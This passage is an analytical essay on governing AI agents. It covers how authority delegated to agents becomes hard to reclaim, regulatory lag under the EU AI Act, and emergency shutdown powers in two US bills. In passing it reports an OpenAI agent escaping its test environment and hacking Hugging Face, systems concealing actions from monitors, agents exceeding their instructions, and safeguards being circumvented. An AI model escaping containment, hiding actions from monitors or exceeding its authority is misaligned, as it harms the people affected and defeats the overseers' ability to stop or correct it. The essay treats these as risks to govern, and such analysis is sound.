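How quickly companies give agents authority also matters because that authority is hard to take back. The more work agents do, the harder it is to return that work to people. For example, if agents work ten times as fast as people, a project whose tasks must be done in sequence would take people ten times as long.

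| Share of the work that agents do | Extra time if people take it back |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 26% | 31% |
| 90% | 426% |

A laboratory might accept a delay of 10% after a worrying incident. It is much less likely to accept one of 426% while its rivals continue at full speed, especially if it expects an early lead to last. Its staff may also be out of practice at the work the agents do. Pistillo and colleagues report that by November 2026 agents at OpenAI's research organisation worked 5.7 workdays for every day that people worked, so people could not simply take over the agents' work.

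Companies therefore need to decide what would make them withdraw authority while that is still easy to do. Claude Code's auto mode has a small-scale version of such a rule. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. A laboratory could stop letting agents choose experiments after a set number of failed tests, and regularly practise running a project without them.

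Authority could also expire by default. The purchasing agent's permission to place irreversible orders could lapse every 90 days unless the company renewed it, and control would then return to the manager. A laboratory under competitive pressure might renew such permissions automatically, so it would need to give the renewal decision to someone who does not gain from the extra speed.

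## How can slow institutions govern systems that change quickly?

A laboratory that expects an early lead to last may not take authority back from its agents unless someone outside can force it to. That outsider would usually have to be a government, and governments revise rules far more slowly than laboratories replace models. Legal scholars call this lag of law behind technology the pacing problem. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), edited by Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert, includes Marchant's argument that legislators write rules for existing technology as if it would not change, and that legislatures, agencies and courts then take years to adjust.

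Acting earlier doesn't solve the problem, because of a dilemma David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. When the packaging company installs its purchasing agent, it can add any restriction by changing a setting, but it doesn't know which ones it needs. Two years later it knows, but its suppliers have reorganised their warehouses around instant orders. Collingridge recommended favouring decisions that are easy to correct.

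The lag matters less where general law already covers new conduct. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this argument without needing a law about chatbots. But courts usually act after the harm has happened, and they decide one case at a time.

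### The EU AI Act's timetable

The European Union's AI Act shows both sides of Collingridge's dilemma. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the dates of the Act's proposal, entry into force and latest delay.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
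| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses begin to apply |
| August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes delaying the duties for high-risk systems |
| 29 June 2026 | The Council of the EU gives the delay its final approval |
| 2 December 2027 | New start date for high-risk uses such as recruitment, originally 2 August 2026 |
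| 2 August 2028 | New start date for high-risk AI in products with their own EU safety rules, originally 2 August 2027 |

Job applicants will therefore get the Act's main protections more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. The latest delay accounts for 16 months of that wait. A laboratory that released models as often as Anthropic released successive Claude Opus models could release six in those 16 months.

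The first proposal came too early to cover systems like ChatGPT, so lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The Act's basic definition of an AI system has lasted better. Nannini and colleagues find that AI agents meet every part of it, because it describes what a system does rather than how engineers build it. The detailed guidance and standards fell behind. By early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents, and most of the technical standards for showing compliance were still working drafts. The standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of the year, months after the original start date.

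The delay was therefore reasonable, but the Council approved it just five weeks before the first duties were due to begin, so companies that had prepared on time had already paid for work that their rivals could now postpone. Some of them may prepare less for the next deadline. Kydland and Prescott described a similar problem, in which people stop relying on a government's plans once they expect it to abandon those plans.

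### Planning up to the next election

Elections can shorten a government's planning horizon. Suppose a safety rule costs $10 million a year for two years and prevents a loss of $100 million in the fifth year. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, preventing that loss is worth about $77 million today. A politician who plans only up to an election in two years counts the costs but none of the benefit.

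Voters may encourage governments to respond to disasters rather than prepare for them. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. It estimated that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of later damage.

The electoral calendar also limits how long legislators have to pass a bill. On 23 July 2026, members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bills on halting dangerous AI systems, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. That Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when any bill it has not passed expires, so supporters had less than six months before they would need to start again.

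But an election can also break a deadlock. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president opposed regulation. After the November midterms, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, predicted more congressional oversight and told AI companies to prepare for inquiries early in the new Congress. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, writes that members of the new Congress want to regulate AI but that their bills will have to survive a presidential veto. An independent agency could plan further ahead than Congress or the president, as Rogoff's central banker does, but voters would find it harder to correct its mistakes.

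### Deciding the response before the capability appears

An if-then commitment lets institutions finish the slow debate about how to respond to a dangerous model before that model exists. A company or government decides now that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer must take certain precautions before using or releasing it. Nobody has to agree on when a model will be able to do this.

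The weak point of an if-then commitment is often its condition, because tests may not show clearly whether it has been met. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with weapons. That was a cautious reading, and a company under more competitive pressure might interpret a similar result differently. A commitment also covers only the dangers foreseen when it was written, so a threshold for biological weapons has no effect on an agent that breaks into another company's computers.

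Companies can usually rewrite their own commitments, too. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to publish a framework stating their risk thresholds, comply with it, and pay for an independent audit every year. But a developer that made a major change to its framework would have up to 30 days afterwards to publish its reasons. It could relax a threshold in the week a model crossed it, as long as the new version still met the government's minimum requirements. If changes took effect only 30 days after publication, outsiders would have time to object.

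Lawsuits may give voluntary promises more force. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging among other things that its public statements about safety were misleading. WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that those commitments match what they tell regulators. The risk of being sued may lead companies to keep more of their promises, but also to make fewer.

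### Rules with review dates

A legislature can set a law's aims and let an agency work out the details and revise them more often. Under the FRONTIER Act, an Under Secretary of Commerce would have to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks within 180 days and review them at least once a year.

The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Under Secretary would review this threshold at least every two years, but could only raise it. Suppose that each year, better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability. A model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 5 × 10²⁵ in two years and fall outside the law, despite being just as dangerous. The restriction protects small developers from an agency that keeps extending its reach. But lowering the threshold is the change most likely to be urgent, and only Congress, the slowest institution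 involved, could do it.

A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This forces lawmakers to review the power, but they may renew it without much thought or fail to renew it at all. In July 2023, Congress let an anti-terrorism programme for high-risk chemical plants lapse, so the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could no longer enforce the plants' security plans, even though the danger remained.

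Legislators can decide whether a rule expires or continues by default according to whether it would be worse to lose a good rule or keep a bad one. A power to shut down companies' systems should probably lapse if nobody renews it, because officials could abuse it. A basic duty to test dangerous models should stay in force until someone replaces it.

### Emergency orders

The two American bills would let the government halt a model without waiting for new legislation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would also require companies to maintain the technical means to shut down their systems.

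| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| When | A model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | A serious incident has occurred |
| How long it lasts | 45 days at most for a provisional order, then 90 days, renewable | No expiry date |
| First appeal | Within 10 days, with a decision 30 days later at most | Within 48 hours, with a decision five days later at most |
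| Maximum penalty for disobeying | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

Under both the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, an order normally stays in force during an appeal. The FRONTIER Act's expiry dates protect a developer from an order that officials forget or prefer not to reconsider, because each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that time. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, if the Secretary fails to answer an appeal in time, the company loses the appeal and has to go to court.

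Intervention under the AI Kill Switch Act could also come too late. The bill counts incidents such as a system concealing its actions from a monitor or causing at least ten deaths, but only if they happen outside "structured testing". *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that the bill came days after an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI was running an internal evaluation at the time, so it could argue that the bill would not have covered the incident. The FRONTIER Act would allow an order before any harm, and it includes models that a company uses only internally. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face incident, one representative wanted to add rules on containing models to the bill.

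An order issued quickly can affect people it wasn't meant to cover. In June 2026, according to Roll Call, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models after Amazon researchers found a way around one model's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. A sudden shutdown could do more harm if hospitals or power companies relied on the model. The AI Kill Switch Act therefore directs officials to consider milder steps, such as slowing a system down or moving its users to an earlier version.

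Even an emergency order is slow compared with an agent. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have up to 72 hours to tell the Secretary. An agent that acts once a second would take 259,200 actions in that time. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 15 days to report an incident, enough time for the same agent to take almost 1.3 million actions. An official can decide whether a model should stay in use, but stopping a running agent requires an automatic mechanism at the company, like a market's circuit breaker. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, no order can recall the model.

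Neither bill had made much progress by the autumn. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where it was referred in July. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills in September.

### Rules that software carries out

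If a law has to be applied within a second, software has to apply it. Blycha and colleagues propose an independent registry that links every agent to a person or company legally responsible for it. Each agent would also have machine-readable legal instruments. Whenever the agent acted, software would evaluate these instruments using the legislation and court decisions in force at that moment. A new limit could then bind every registered agent as soon as it became law, and revoking an agent's registered authority would work as a legal kill switch.

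*Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) sketches a similar check for use inside companies. Software would permit an action, modify it, block it or refer it to a person, usually in less than a tenth of a second. That would be quick enough to check every order from a purchasing agent that acts once a second, but nobody has tested the design.

Some legal duties suit this treatment much better than others.

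| Duty | What software can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Spend at most $10,000 a day with one supplier | The whole rule | Where to set the limit |
| Do not trade with companies under sanctions | Whether a company is on the list | Whether an unlisted company is a front for a listed one |
| Keep personal data no longer than necessary | The age of each record | How long is necessary |
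| Take reasonable care in choosing suppliers | Whether the agent made the required checks | Whether those checks were enough |

The danger is that officials will replace a duty that needs judgement with a calculation. Blycha and colleagues cite Australia's Robodebt scheme, which looked for overpaid welfare benefits. It spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, appeared to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight of unemployment. The software did the sum correctly, but the law based benefits on what people had actually earned in each fortnight. In 2020, the government announced refunds for about 470,000 debts.

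Blycha and colleagues distinguish deterministic clauses, which have fixed answers, from clauses that need "semantic evaluation", meaning that someone or something must interpret them. A language model that interprets these clauses may misread the law in thousands of cases before a court corrects it. Referring every doubtful case to a person would again leave cases waiting for human review. A sensible division is to let software block clear violations at once and hold uncertain actions only if they would be hard to undo. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits, and nothing in the design would stop an agent whose owner never registered it.

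### What a duty of human oversight requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. For most systems, the article doesn't require a person to approve each action, so a fast agent can comply in principle.

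Suppose a recruitment agent rejects one applicant every ten seconds. A manager who checks it once a day could find 8,640 rejections already sent. If the agent has to hold each rejection for two days, the manager can correct a faulty rule before any applicant hears from the company. The agent still decides just as quickly, but the manager keeps control over the result. A stop button alone would not give the manager this control, because the rejections would have gone out before the manager pressed it.

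Gardhouse and colleagues nevertheless consider the Act's approach to oversight poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people. They argue that the Act treats an AI system as having clear boundaries and a stable level of risk once it is in use. Their example is an agent that Anthropic built to run an office vending machine. After early losses, an improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Anyone testing it in one office would have learned little about its risk in the other.

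An agent's behaviour can also drift while it is in use. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its provider can't trace such changes. Responsibility is also divided, since different companies may supply the model, build the agent and use it. The company best placed to notice a change may therefore not be able to explain it.

Many agents will fall outside Article 14. The purchasing agent meets the definition of an AI system, but buying boxes is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. General law may still require oversight. Blycha and colleagues argue that a company can't defend itself by saying that an agent's exact mistake was unpredictable, because the legal test is whether that kind of harm was foreseeable. Agents have now exceeded their instructions often enough to make such harm foreseeable. In their view, a responsible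 director could not approve an agent without measures that limit its authority and allow the company to revoke that authority.

This reading is persuasive because it requires precautions that companies can take in advance, rather than attention that nobody could sustain. It is less certain how courts will apply it. The California case against OpenAI will test which safeguards are adequate, and may take years to resolve.

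### Should institutions speed up or AI slow down?

Slow procedures can prevent mistakes. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to follow the standard American procedure for new regulations, which normally requires them to publish a draft and consider comments from anyone affected. A short consultation might have improved the June export controls, since Anthropic could have told the Commerce Department that the company had no way to distinguish foreign users from Americans. People may also be more willing to accept a rule they dislike if they had a chance to object.

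But slow institutions also hold back benefits. Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, compares AI agents to electricity and the petrol engine in 1885. A farmer could soon light the kitchen, but the larger gains from tractors and water pumps had to wait for new tools, larger farms, mechanics and power grids. Bryan expects the benefits of agents to lag behind their abilities, perhaps by many years, because laws and organisations have to change first. For example, companies need a way to verify whom an agent represents before they can safely accept its orders. A government that quickly settles how this verification works makes agents both safer and more useful, without loosening its rules.

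AI could speed up some of this work by comparing drafts, summarising comments or finding conflicts between laws. The gain is limited, as it is in software development. The AI Act took 40 months from proposal to entry into force. If ten of those months had been spent on drafting and analysis, and AI had made that work ten times faster, the Act would still have taken 31 months. Most of the rest is negotiation between people with different interests. Lobbyists can also use AI to produce more comments and amendments, which could make the process longer.

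The other option is to slow the technology down, and in September 2026 some of its developers asked for this. According to Lau and colleagues, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow AI development. OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to slow down and paused the training of its most capable models. On 29 September, leading AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump, who had called warnings about AI a "hoax" earlier that month. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a proposal that went much further, which would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry.

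Voluntary pauses are fragile because each company gains if it continues while the others stop. Suppose each company gets 10 if all cooperate and 8 if all cheat, while a company that cheats alone gets 18. A company that expects the race to last two years on average will then keep to a pause only if its rivals would discover a breach and respond within about five months. This assumes the cheat's advantage disappears once the others respond. If an early lead lasts, as AI companies expect, discovering the breach later is not enough, and rivals would need to check one another during the pause, for example by letting inspectors monitor how much computing power each company uses for training.

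Governments need the same kind of information before they can set a pace for AI development. Pistillo and colleagues point out that AI companies' disclosures of how much research they hand over to agents are currently voluntary, irregular and based on the companies' own measures. They propose a minimum reporting standard that a US government centre could draw up quickly and strengthen over time. The standard would be easy to correct, as Collingridge advised, and useful whether or not governments later decide to slow development.

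A pause also has to be long enough for a slow institution to finish something. If Congress had already passed the FRONTIER Act, six months would be about enough time for the Commerce Department to write its first rules under it, but far too little to negotiate another AI Act. Companies could instead pause until a specific task is complete, such as an independent test of whether they can shut their agents down. The task might never be finished, so they would also need to agree on who decides when it is complete.

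International agreements usually take even longer. A year would be fast for a treaty among rivals, though it may be enough to agree on common reporting and inspections. Negotiators may not have much longer than that. According to Pistillo and colleagues, leading AI companies expect their agents to be developing their own successors without human involvement sometime in 2027 or 2028.
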